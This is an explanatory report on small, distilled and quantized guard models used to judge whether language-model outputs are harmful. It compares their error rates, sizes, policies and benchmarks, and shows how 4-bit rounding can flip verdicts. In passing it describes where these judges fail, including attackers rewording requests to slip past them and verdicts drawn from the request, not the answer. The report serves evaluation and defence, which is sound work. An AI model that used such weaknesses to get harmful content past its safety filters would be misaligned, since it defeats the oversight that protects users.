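# Small and compressed safety classifiers as judges of harmful content

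## Safety judges, compression and the ways a verdict can be wrong

A safety judge is an automated system that labels text as harmful or harmless. Researchers run judges over a language model's answers to count how often the model goes along with harmful requests. Companies also build judges into live products as filters that block or flag content. Both uses can involve a lot of text. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran one judge over 23,280 answers for a single study, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Each verdict takes memory, time and money, so people often pick a small judge or compress a large one, but the verdicts may not be as sound.

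Suppose a user asks three models for an email that pretends to be from a bank and persuades the recipient to give up a password. One model declines. Another writes a polished email with a plausible reason for urgency and a space for the link. The third, a very small model, produces "Dear customer customer your account account is the bank please the password" and continues like that until it reaches its length limit. Each of the three is a judged model, meaning a model whose output a judge labels.

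The same request can lead to a harmless refusal or a harmful polished email, so a judge must read the answer to get both right. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested this with matched pairs, each made of one request with a safe and an unsafe answer. The first version of their judge, trained on ordinary data, handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it had learned to judge the request. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data had any safe text before the harm began, so the opening of an answer added little information beyond the request. Some answers open with a refusal and then supply the procedure anyway. Lenin and colleagues label these unsafe because the label depends on the content, including what follows the refusal.

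The garbled email is harder to classify. It would be no use to a fraudster, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of harmful requests with its own classifier, would count it as harmless, because its criterion for harmful compliance is an unambiguous and non-minimal instance of what the user asked for. But the email isn't a refusal either, so a study that treats everything except refusal as compliance will give it the same label as the polished one. Guard models, which are language models trained specifically to act as safety judges, may also label it unsafe because of the request. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) describes a test on the Llama Guard family in which a single space replaced every answer. The models still leaned further towards "unsafe" when the request was unsafe. A judge that relies on the request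 when the answer is empty may well do the same when the answer is nonsense, although a blank is not the same as a page of repeated words.

### Kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least computation is a keyword list. Abbas and colleagues tested one that reports a refusal if the first 200 characters of an answer contain any of 30 phrases, such as "i cannot", "i'm sorry" or "as an ai". It also counts an empty answer as a refusal. Against the labels of two human annotators, the list found 33.3% of the refusals. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the list did not match, and other refusals began only after a long preamble. The researchers had deliberately included examples of both failures in the sample, so 33.3% is lower than the list would score on ordinary output. Outside those two groups, it found 60.0%. After the researchers fixed the apostrophes and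 scanned the whole answer, it found 80.0% of the refusals in the full sample. Even a perfect list would detect only refusal, so it would still count the garbled email as compliance.

Guard models classify text by its meaning, but they do not all assess the same things. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three of them. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, gives one "safe" or "unsafe" label based on a standard list of hazards. ShieldGemma, from Google, gives a separate probability for each of four policies, and the study counts an answer as flagged if any of the four exceeds 0.5. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels refusal and harmfulness separately, so it is the best suited to the garbled email, which can be neither a refusal nor harmful. The study labels an answer unsafe when at least two of the three models flag it.

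A third option is to give a general-purpose model a grading prompt. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) uses a rubric written for each request, with slots for the question, the answer and the safety category, and gives the judge nothing else. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes general-purpose models as the default scoring method in recent safety evaluations, and as flexible and sensitive to context but expensive at scale.

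The distinction between guard models and general models has become less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model trained for safety classification that takes a written policy along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model. This approach is slower than using a conventional classifier, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

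### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model is a language model, so it only continues a text, and its prompt is arranged so that the next word is the verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with a template of four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's answer, the conversation itself, and the required output format. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The answer belongs under criminal planning, even though the question is harmless. Changing a few words in the instruction switches which of the two is assessed.

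At this point the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In Llama Guard "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so only two of those scores matter. If *u* is the score of "unsafe" and *s* the score of "safe", the formula that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives for turning them into a probability is

p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*u*))

and the judge flags the item if this probability reaches a threshold. Only the gap between the two scores counts. With *u* = 2 and *s* = 1 the probability is about 0.73, which is harmful at a threshold of 0.5 and harmless at a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items and also flags more harmless ones. A study that saves only the word "safe" or "unsafe" loses the chance to move the threshold afterwards.

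Some guard models base their verdict on the scores of the words "yes" and "no". Mistral AI's Shieldstral asks a yes-or-no question about the content and compares the two scores, with a threshold of 0.5. One training example in *Shieldstral* (2026) pairs a question about making a weapon at home with an answer that declines. The judge must decide whether the answer promotes physical violence, and the correct output is "no". IBM's Granite Guardian also uses "Yes" and "No", but *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the variants of each word among the most likely next tokens, so that a stray capital or space does not distort the result. Scoring the first token fails for a guard model that writes its verdict as a line of labelled text. *OpenGuardrails* points out that if the output always begins with the word "Safety", the scores for the first token carry no information about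 the verdict.

HaloGuard 2.0 computes a probability after every token of an answer and flags the answer as soon as one probability reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70.

### Why people shrink judges, and how

A filter adds delay and cost to every request it screens, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* stresses, without adding a feature users asked for. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower reasoning model should review. Researchers run short of memory instead. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), WildGuard and the model it judged did not fit together on one graphics processor, so the researchers generated all the answers and unloaded the judged model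 before loading WildGuard. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says that Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters (the stored numbers that make up a model), runs on a single 16 GB graphics processor.

Quantization reduces a model's bit width, the number of bits used to store each parameter, typically from 16 to 8 or 4. The model keeps all its parameters, but their values become less precise.

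Pruning removes parts of a model, which can be whole layers or units, or individual parameters scattered through the network. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page lists Meta's Llama Guard 4, a safety judge, as a pruned version of Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), pruning and distillation differ from quantization in that both leave a model with fewer parameters.

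Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label roughly 97,000 prompts and trained several small classifiers on those labels. One student takes about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor, while guard models of the usual size take seconds. The smallest text-generating student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, against 4.8% for the teacher, although the guard models did better on a cleaner reference set. The researchers scored all the models on labels that did not come from the teacher. A student can learn the teacher's mistakes, and a test against the teacher's own labels would count them as correct.

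*Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists these three as the most common compression methods and notes that combining pruning with quantization can greatly shrink a model with minimal loss of accuracy. That claim is about language models in general, so a judge's errors need to be counted separately.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical judge reviews 1,000 answers, 100 of which are harmful. Its recall is 0.90, so it flags 90% of the harmful answers, and its specificity is 0.95, so it passes 95% of the harmless ones.

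| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The other rates follow from the cells.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 135 / 1,000 | 13.5% |
| Miss rate (harmful answers not flagged) | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| False positive rate (harmless answers flagged) | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Precision (flagged answers that are harmful) | 90 / 135 | 66.7% |
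| F1 | 2 × 0.667 × 0.90 / (0.667 + 0.90) | 0.77 |

The judge wrongly flags only one harmless answer in twenty, but a third of its flags are wrong because there are nine times as many harmless answers as harmful ones. Precision falls further as prevalence, the true share of harmful items, decreases. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, leaves out the 855 harmless answers that the judge passed correctly. Accuracy includes them and is much higher, at 94.5%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 90% here.

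Studies often report the share of cases flagged as harmful as their main result. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate as the percentage of test cases in which the tested model shows the harmful behaviour, and in practice a classifier decides which cases those are. A researcher using the judge in the table would report a rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%.

Real judges can do worse than this one. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 has a false positive rate of 4.9%, almost the same as in the table, but a miss rate of 30.1%. That comes to about 69 false positives and 85 misses in 1,689 answers. The flagged share works out to just under 16%, close to the true 16.7%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. About 154 verdicts are still wrong, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

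On 86 answers with human labels, Abbas and colleagues found that WildGuard's harmful verdicts had a recall of 81.5% and a precision of 78.6%. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 55.6% and a precision of 50.0%. They had picked many of the answers because automated judges disagreed about them, so these figures don't measure performance on ordinary traffic. The human labels are also open to dispute, since the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.380 before they settled their differences.

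### A compressed judge or a compressed judged model

Compression can enter a safety evaluation at two points. The student models of da Cruz Filho and colleagues are compressed judges. They and their teacher label the same texts, so any difference between their verdicts comes from the judge.

Abbas and colleagues compressed the judged models and kept the judges the same. They had eight small models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, answer the same requests in their original 16-bit form and again at 8 and 4 bits. WildGuard recorded 3.9 percentage points more harmful answers at 4 bits than for the originals. The increase may be a real change in how the models behave, or the judge may make more mistakes on the kind of text that a 4-bit model writes. Telling these apart usually requires human labels. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* also studies compression of the judged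 model, but of its working memory during generation rather than its parameters.

Most published evidence is about compressed models whose outputs are being judged, not compressed judges. Running an uncompressed WildGuard on the output of 4-bit models does not measure how a 4-bit WildGuard would perform, though the two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because both involve the same terms (4-bit, safety, WildGuard). A laboratory short of memory may run a 4-bit judge on a 4-bit model's answers. If the number of answers judged harmful then changes, nobody can tell from that number alone which compression caused the change.

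## Choosing how large a judge to use

Several developers train the same guard model at two or three sizes, so a user who wants a smaller judge can sometimes pick the smallest version instead of compressing a larger one. For English text, the published F1 scores of different sizes often differ by only a point or two. The gap is much wider for requests in less common languages, and two sizes with similar F1 scores can still differ greatly in false positives.

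### Sizes within one family

Comparisons within a model family are the most informative because the models share training data and a policy, which is the definition of harmful content that a judge applies. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) covers models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (0.6B, 4B and 8B), built from a shared collection of 1.19 million examples. Benchmarks usually score requests ("prompts") and answers ("responses") separately. The table gives average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

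| Qwen3Guard, average F1 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese requests | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Multilingual requests (RTP-LX) | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual answers (PolyGuard) | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

Going from the 8B model to the 0.6B lowers scores by 1.9 points on English requests and by the same amount on English answers. On multilingual requests the drop is 10.2 points, mostly from languages other than English. The score falls from 92.1 to 90.2 in English but from 88.4 to 75.7 in Arabic. For answers, the 8B model has almost no advantage over the 4B in any row. Size also matters little for detecting refusals. On WildGuardTest, the 0.6B model detects 96.8% of them and the 8B detects 98.6%.

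These averages overstate how well all three models would perform in use. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a user can count as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). For each benchmark, Qwen Team used whichever mode scored higher, but a user has to choose before seeing any correct labels. With one mode for all seven English request benchmarks, the 0.6B model averages about 84.7 and the 8B about 86.3. Both models lose more than three points, but the gap between them hardly changes. On other benchmarks, the mode matters far more than the size. Averaged over thirty of the less common languages in RTP-LX, the 8B model scores 43.9 in loose mode, while the 0.6B scores 72.2 in strict mode. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard's score rises from 82.6 at 0.6B to 87.1 at 8B in loose mode, but falls from 79.9 to 78.9 in strict mode.

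Qwen Team's results for ShieldGemma show a similar pattern. The 27B version is no better than the 9B on English requests (70.0 against 70.4), but it is 3.7 points better on English answers and 6 points better on multilingual requests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy and reasons about it, comes in 20B and 120B versions. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The 120B model scored 46.3% and the 20B scored 43.6%. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, both have an F1 of 82.9. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a public chatbot, the 20B has a slightly higher F1 (79.9 against 79.3).

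An outside test also favours the smaller version. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on 3,195 requests and 4,338 answers. They work at Reflection, which was releasing its own judge, and they wrote both the test set and the policy. Qwen3Guard used its built-in policy, while the other judges in the table used Reflection's. The recall column is calculated from their reported F1 scores and false positive counts.

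| Judge | Text | F1 | False positive rate | Recall | Recall with at most 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Requests | 76.5 | 4.8% | 65% | 66.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Requests | 74.7 | 5.1% | 63% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Requests | 78.4 | 29.3% | 86% | 43.2% |
| Shieldstral 3B | Requests | 73.5 | 17.4% | 70% | 40.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Answers | 67.9 | 10.1% | 68% | 35.4% |
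| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Answers | 64.7 | 8.6% | 61% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Answers | 73.9 | 6.4% | 71% | 66.3% |
| Shieldstral 3B | Answers | 71.0 | 4.5% | 63% | 65.7% |

The 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss-safeguard differ less in computation per token than in total size, because each uses only some of its parameters for any one token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger. The smaller model also wrote about twice as much reasoning per item, which may explain why it did better. Overall, the two needed almost the same amount of computation, although the 120B takes up far more memory.

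On requests, Shieldstral loses much of its recall when its threshold is raised to meet the 5% false positive limit, while gpt-oss-safeguard 20B loses none. The reverse happens on answers, where the 20B's recall falls from 68% to 35% because a reasoning model's scores tend to sit close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. The two judges' F1 scores on answers differ by only three points, but at the same false positive limit Shieldstral catches nearly twice as many harmful answers as the 20B.

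*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives another example of a difference that F1 can miss. It compares two multilingual guard models called Polyglot, at 1.7B and 4B. The larger model's F1 is only about one point higher on each aggregate (on French requests, 87.9 against 86.4), but it flags fewer than half as many items in PHTest, a set of requests that look harmful but mostly aren't. That could matter more than the point of F1 for a product whose users often ask innocent questions about poisons or weapons. Llama Guard 3 also comes in several sizes, but its 8B, 1B and 4-bit versions are best compared together in the discussion of compression.

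### The argument for better data

Mistral AI argues that a small model can beat much larger ones if it has the right training data. Its example is Shieldstral, the 3B judge that answers a yes-or-no question about a text. *Shieldstral* reports that the model has an average F1 of 84.9 on the text benchmarks, which cover requests and answers in English and other languages. This matches the average of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, a model nearly seven times as large.

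Of the 54.1 million samples in the training set, 45.2 million come from public text datasets. These datasets differ in how they define and label harm, so Mistral's researchers rewrote every item as an instruction, a question and a text. The instruction sets how strict the model should be. The researchers used strict instructions for data on adversarial attacks and lenient ones for data on answer quality. The model could then learn each dataset's threshold instead of averaging them.

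The researchers also paired the same text with different questions. A violent text gets "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about a harm absent from the text. They had a language model check the labels and dropped the samples where it disagreed. For another 4.4 million samples, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. The remaining 4.5 million samples involve images. Finally, they blended the parameters of a model trained on the public data and one trained on both the public and generated data, with a small share from the ordinary instruction-following model.

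The researchers tested these stages separately and kept the model's size constant, so the effect of each stage is visible. The test used harm categories designed independently of the training categories. The model had a recall of 46.0% and an F1 of 61.1 when trained on public data alone. Adding the generated samples raised recall to 95.0% and F1 to 84.4, and blending raised F1 to 88.7. This is good evidence that data can matter a great deal, although the same language models generated the test items and the training samples. On a separate test set made with different language models, Shieldstral scored 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scored 94.1.

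The "seven times" also overstates the saving in computation, because it compares total parameters, which determine memory. Shieldstral uses all of its parameters for every token, about as many as the 20B model uses per token. Ovalle and colleagues estimate that Shieldstral needs about two-thirds as much computation per item as the 20B model, and most of that saving comes from giving a one-word verdict without written reasoning.

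HaloGuard 2.0, the 0.8B judge whose verdicts at first depended on the request and not the answer, supports Mistral's case. Lenin and colleagues trained it further on 106,043 answers built around its mistakes, then averaged the resulting model with the first version. Its F1 on six English answer benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false positives fell by 38%. That F1 gain is more than five times what Qwen3Guard gains on English answers when it grows from 0.6B to 8B. The whole English training set was about 1% of the size of Shieldstral's.

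*UniGuard* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It gave 0.6B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard the same extra training and tested them on kinds of safety task that the training had not covered. The larger versions were only marginally better, and the 8B did not consistently beat the 4B. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a 0.3B classifier comes within 1.4 points of the best model, while ShieldGemma 27B, the largest in the comparison, does worse than several much smaller ones.

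### The argument for scale

*OpenGuardrails*, by contrast, reports a strong correlation between a judge's size and its performance, especially across languages and against attackers who reword a request to get it past the judge. According to the paper, models with 4B parameters or fewer handle ambiguous or reworded text poorly, and models with 10B or more handle it better.

The paper supports this with results from its own judge, built on a 14B model, which averages 97.3 on multilingual requests and 97.2 on multilingual answers, compared with 85.0 and 77.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B. But that judge comes in only one size, so its lead could come from its training data rather than its size. The table for multilingual requests also has errors. It lists 85.0 for Qwen3Guard 4B, which is the score that Qwen Team reports for the 8B.

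There is better evidence for scale elsewhere. Qwen3Guard's ten-point gain on multilingual requests comes from models with the same training data, so size is the likeliest cause. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, includes requests in disguised form, and within each family of guard models the larger versions consistently detected more. (It also found that YuFeng-XGuard 8B beat Qwen3Guard 8B, and suggests that more training data was the reason, since both start from the same base model.)

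Even *Shieldstral* reports some results that favor larger judges. On English requests in two multilingual benchmarks, the 3B model beats gpt-oss-safeguard 20B by 91.4 to 87.7. But it loses by 55.5 to 78.5 on Indonesian requests and by 68.7 to 82.3 on requests in the less common languages. On answers in those less common languages, it trails by only 88.5 to 90.3.

A small judge can handle Indonesian and the less common languages if its developers trained it for them, so a user working in Indonesian doesn't necessarily need a 20B model. In the same table, a 4B model from NVIDIA scores 77.0 on Indonesian requests and 83.7 on the less common languages, slightly more than the 20B model on the latter. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes it as fine-tuned on multilingual safety data. Size seems to help most where training data is scarce, and a user can often check this directly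 in each language before paying for a larger model.

### Why F1 misleads when policies differ

Suppose one judge's developers counted insults as harmful and another's did not. On a benchmark that labels insults harmless, every insult the first judge flags is a false positive, even though its developers intended it to flag insults. These false positives lower its F1, and readers can't tell from the score whether the judge classified text incorrectly by its own definition of harm or used a different definition from the benchmark's.

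In Qwen Team's results, WildGuard outscores ShieldGemma 9B by 89.4 to 70.3 on Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, but ShieldGemma leads by 82.1 to 72.1 on the more permissive OpenAI moderation set, so neither judge is better in general. Qwen Team found such inconsistencies more pronounced for requests than for answers. It suggests that some benchmarks label borderline requests as safe because the model may still answer safely, while others label them as unsafe from the start. *GuardSet-X* (2025) adds that many benchmarks rest on improvised lists of risks, and that the same category can mean different things in different fields.

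Giving every judge the same written policy doesn't solve the problem if the benchmark's labels follow a different policy. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard score 82.9 on the OpenAI moderation set with OpenAI's own policies, but Ovalle and colleagues got 72.0 for the 20B and 61.9 for the 120B with Reflection's policy. The two tests may differ in other settings too, but the drops are far larger than any difference OpenAI found between the sizes.

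Ovalle and colleagues also tried removing the conflict. They had two large language models check the items in ten public benchmark sets against Reflection's policy, and dropped the roughly 16% whose labels both models rejected. On requests, Shieldstral led gpt-oss-safeguard 20B by 81.9 to 72.2 before the filtering and trailed it by 87.4 to 88.6 afterwards. When they repeated items so that each set was half harmful, Shieldstral led again, by 90.6 to 86.7. On answers it led throughout. Part of Shieldstral's original lead probably came from learning how public datasets label content, which helps only users who would label it the same way.

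Iris Content Guard did best on Reflection's own test set, which applies the policy Reflection trained it on. It scored 88.8 on requests and 89.0 on answers, more than ten points above every other guard model. Iris was pruned from a larger model and uses 3.2 billion parameters per token. Because Reflection wrote both the test set and the training material, these scores are weak evidence of how Iris would do under someone else's policy.

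*CHILLGuard* (2026) reports a similar result on its own Chinese test set. In one group of harm categories, Qwen3Guard 0.6B averages 49.1 in loose mode and 76.4 in strict mode, while a 1.7B model trained for those categories reaches 82.2. Switching the 0.6B model to strict mode takes no extra training or compute and closes most of the gap.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared a range of guard models in partnership with NVIDIA. It says it conducted the analysis independently, but several of the models are NVIDIA's. The others include Qwen3Guard 8B, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, two versions of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard.

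Each model classified the same 7,232 requests: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, a hand-written set in which 250 safe requests contain alarming words. The models judged only requests, and the testers left the answer slot empty in templates that had one. The ranking is therefore relevant to screening users' requests, but it doesn't show which judge to use on a model's answers.

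Differences in policy are a problem here too. Models with a built-in policy used it, while those that accept a written policy received a broad one from Artificial Analysis. The policy used for ShieldGemma covered more than its four advertised categories.

The headline score is the plain average of F1 on the three sets, so one XSTest request counts as much as about eleven from ToxicChat. F1 also depends on how common harmful requests are, and about 7% of ToxicChat's requests are toxic, while 44% of XSTest's are unsafe. A judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both sets would have an F1 of about 0.92 on XSTest and 0.70 on ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity, which are better figures for choosing a judge.

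### A procedure for choosing

Size should be the last thing to settle, because the other choices can each change the result by more than size does.

1. Start with the policy. Write down what counts as harmful for the study or product, and rule out judges whose categories leave part of it out. If no built-in policy fits, use a judge that accepts a written one. OpenAI recommends a reasoning judge of this kind for nuanced subjects or where labelled examples are scarce.

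2. Check the languages one by one. A multilingual average can hide a result like Shieldstral's 55.5 on Indonesian requests.

3. Decide whether the judge will label requests or answers, and use only scores for that task. A study of how often a model complies with harmful requests needs scores for answers.

4. Work out what each kind of error costs. Take 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. At the rates Ovalle and colleagues measured, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode would catch about 86 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 2,900 harmless ones. gpt-oss-safeguard 20B would catch about 65 and wrongly flag about 475. Qwen3Guard has the higher F1 on their test set, but a team with two reviewers could not use it at that setting.

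5. Now compare sizes. Label a sample of the texts that the judge will really see, set each candidate's threshold to the same false positive rate, and take the smallest one whose recall is acceptable. The sample needs to be fairly large. With 200 harmful items, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, which is wider than most of the English gaps between sizes. Running every candidate on the same items helps, because the items on which two judges disagree show directly what the smaller one misses.

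## Compressing a judge and testing whether its verdicts change

A team can shrink its chosen judge further by storing the parameters in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to roughly a quarter. The judge's benchmark score usually drops only a little, but many verdicts can change while the score stays steady, because new mistakes and corrections cancel out.

### Rounding to 4 bits

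Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. A quantizer, the program that does the compressing, therefore replaces each weight (another word for a parameter) with one of 16 whole numbers and stores a scale for converting them back. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), Meta's account of a 4-bit safety judge, uses the whole numbers from −8 to 7 and one scale for each group of 256 weights. The scale depends on the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign:

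scale = max|*w*| / 7.5

The quantizer divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and moves anything outside the range to the nearest end of it. When the model runs, it multiplies the whole number by the scale again. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the scale is 0.02, and four of the weights might come out like this:

| Original weight | Weight / scale | Whole number | Weight the model uses |
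|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 7.5 | 7 (8 is out of range) | 0.14 |
| 0.033 | 1.65 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.008 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.071 | −3.55 | −4 | −0.08 |

The second weight is now about a fifth too large, and the third has become 0. One unusually large weight increases these errors across its whole group. If the maximum were 0.60, the scale would be 0.08 and the weight of 0.033 would also become 0. Smaller groups limit how many weights are affected but need more scales. At 8 bits there are 256 values, so the same method gives the original group a scale of about 0.0012, and 0.033 becomes 0.0329.

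### How rounding changes a verdict

A judge's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" come from long sums in which many of the rounding errors cancel, but the remaining errors shift the gap between the two scores. Suppose an item has a gap of +0.2 in favour of "unsafe", which gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.55. If compression moves the gap to −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, and at a threshold of 0.5 the verdict changes from harmful to harmless. The same shift would lower the probability for an item with a gap of 4 from 0.982 to 0.973, leaving its verdict unchanged.

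Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, work out when quantization cannot change which option scores highest. The top option's lead must exceed twice the largest rounding error, because its score could fall by that amount while a rival's rises by the same amount. For example, if neither of a judge's scores moves by more than 0.3, any verdict with a gap above 0.6 is safe at a threshold of 0.5. They found that most inputs to ordinary classifiers have a wide enough gap, since training pushes the correct class away from the others, but that few search queries do. A guard model is trained as a classifier, so most of its verdicts are probably safe, but borderline ones could still change.

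Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, estimate how great that risk is. They studied reward models, which score two answers to the same request and prefer the one with the higher score. If *m* is the gap between the scores before compression and σ is the standard deviation of the changes that compression makes to such gaps, their formula is

P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a gap equal to σ has a 16% chance of flipping, and one with a gap of 2σ has a 2.3% chance. Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had gaps below 2σ.

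The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30. It did worse on general-purpose models that choose between answers A and B, although these models, like guard models, reach a verdict by comparing the scores of two tokens. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. The gap between the two scores is therefore good for finding doubtful verdicts, but a team that wants to know its judge's flip rate should measure it.

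### Meta's 4-bit Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 in 2024 for phones and other small devices. Its researchers combined several kinds of compression.

The researchers pruned layers and units from a 1B model and then used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights to 4 bits and converts them back before each calculation so that the model learns to work with rounded weights. The training also rounded the inputs to each layer to 8 bits, with a new scale for every token. The researchers rounded the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, without this training because rounding it this way barely affected accuracy.

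The output layer of a Llama 3 model computes a score for each of about 128,000 tokens, but a Llama Guard verdict needs only 20 of them. The researchers also kept only the part of the layer that scores those 20, which saves memory without changing their scores.

The training also included distillation from an 8B judge, which added 1.3 points of F1. (The paper identifies this teacher as Llama Guard 2 in one place and Llama Guard 3 in another.)

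These are the English results, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Model | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.899 | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B, 4-bit | 0.904 | 8.4% |

The 4-bit model does slightly better than the 1B model on both measures, but it also had an 8B teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that rounding to 4 bits is harmless. If distillation added the same 1.3 points on this test set, the 4-bit model's F1 without it would be about 0.891, below the 1B model's. To isolate the effect of rounding, the researchers would have to compare the pruned and distilled model at 16 bits and at 4 bits.

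A distilled model can also match the original's accuracy and still make different decisions. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) trained a small 4-bit image classifier to imitate its uncompressed original. The training could preserve or even improve accuracy, but the 4-bit version selected for its accuracy changed 16.7% of decisions on images held back from training. A research group that replaces its judge with a distilled version should therefore rejudge its old results before comparing them with new ones.

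The 4-bit Llama Guard had a lower false positive rate than the 1B model in English, but a higher rate in six of the eight other languages and the same rate in the remaining two. Its F1 was equal or higher in four of those eight languages, although the paper's text claims gains in five. A team that read only the English results would therefore get the wrong idea about false positives in most of the other languages.

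All these figures come from Meta's internal test set, so nobody outside the company can check the labels or examine the items the models disagree on.

### Compression without retraining

Quantization-aware training takes suitable data and a lot of computing, so people who did not build a judge usually compress the finished model instead. This tends to reduce the performance of general-purpose models only slightly. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) reports that quantized Llama 3.1 models kept about 99% of their average benchmark score, although a 4-bit version of the 8B model kept only 96.9% of its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

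*OpenGuardrails* reports a similar result for a safety judge, a 14B guard model compressed with GPTQ. This method runs sample texts through the model and picks rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. According to the paper, the compressed judge kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy, used 4.2 times less memory and responded 3.7 times faster. The paper also describes it as a 3.3B model, but quantization doesn't remove parameters, so that number probably comes from counting several 4-bit weights as one.

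The paper has no table of scores before and after compression, so readers can't see which languages or categories lost accuracy. The 98% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. The compressed judge averages an F1 of 87.1 on English requests. If that is 98% of the original score, the original had about 88.9. The loss of 1.8 points would be slightly larger than the gap of 1.5 or 1.6 points between the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard in the paper's results for the same benchmarks.

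In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report results for a judge of images before and after compression. They compressed the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read, to 4 bits and left its weights unchanged.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (broad) | 92.0% | 91.3% | −0.7 |
| VisionHarm-C (broad) | 91.3% | 91.0% | −0.3 |
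| UnsafeBench (broad) | 71.4% | 70.8% | −0.6 |
| LLaVAGuard (broad) | 79.5% | 77.2% | −2.3 |
| Hanging | 82.2% | 77.7% | −4.5 |
| Weapons | 98.9% | 100.0% | +1.1 |
| Sexual content | 95.1% | 92.5% | −2.6 |
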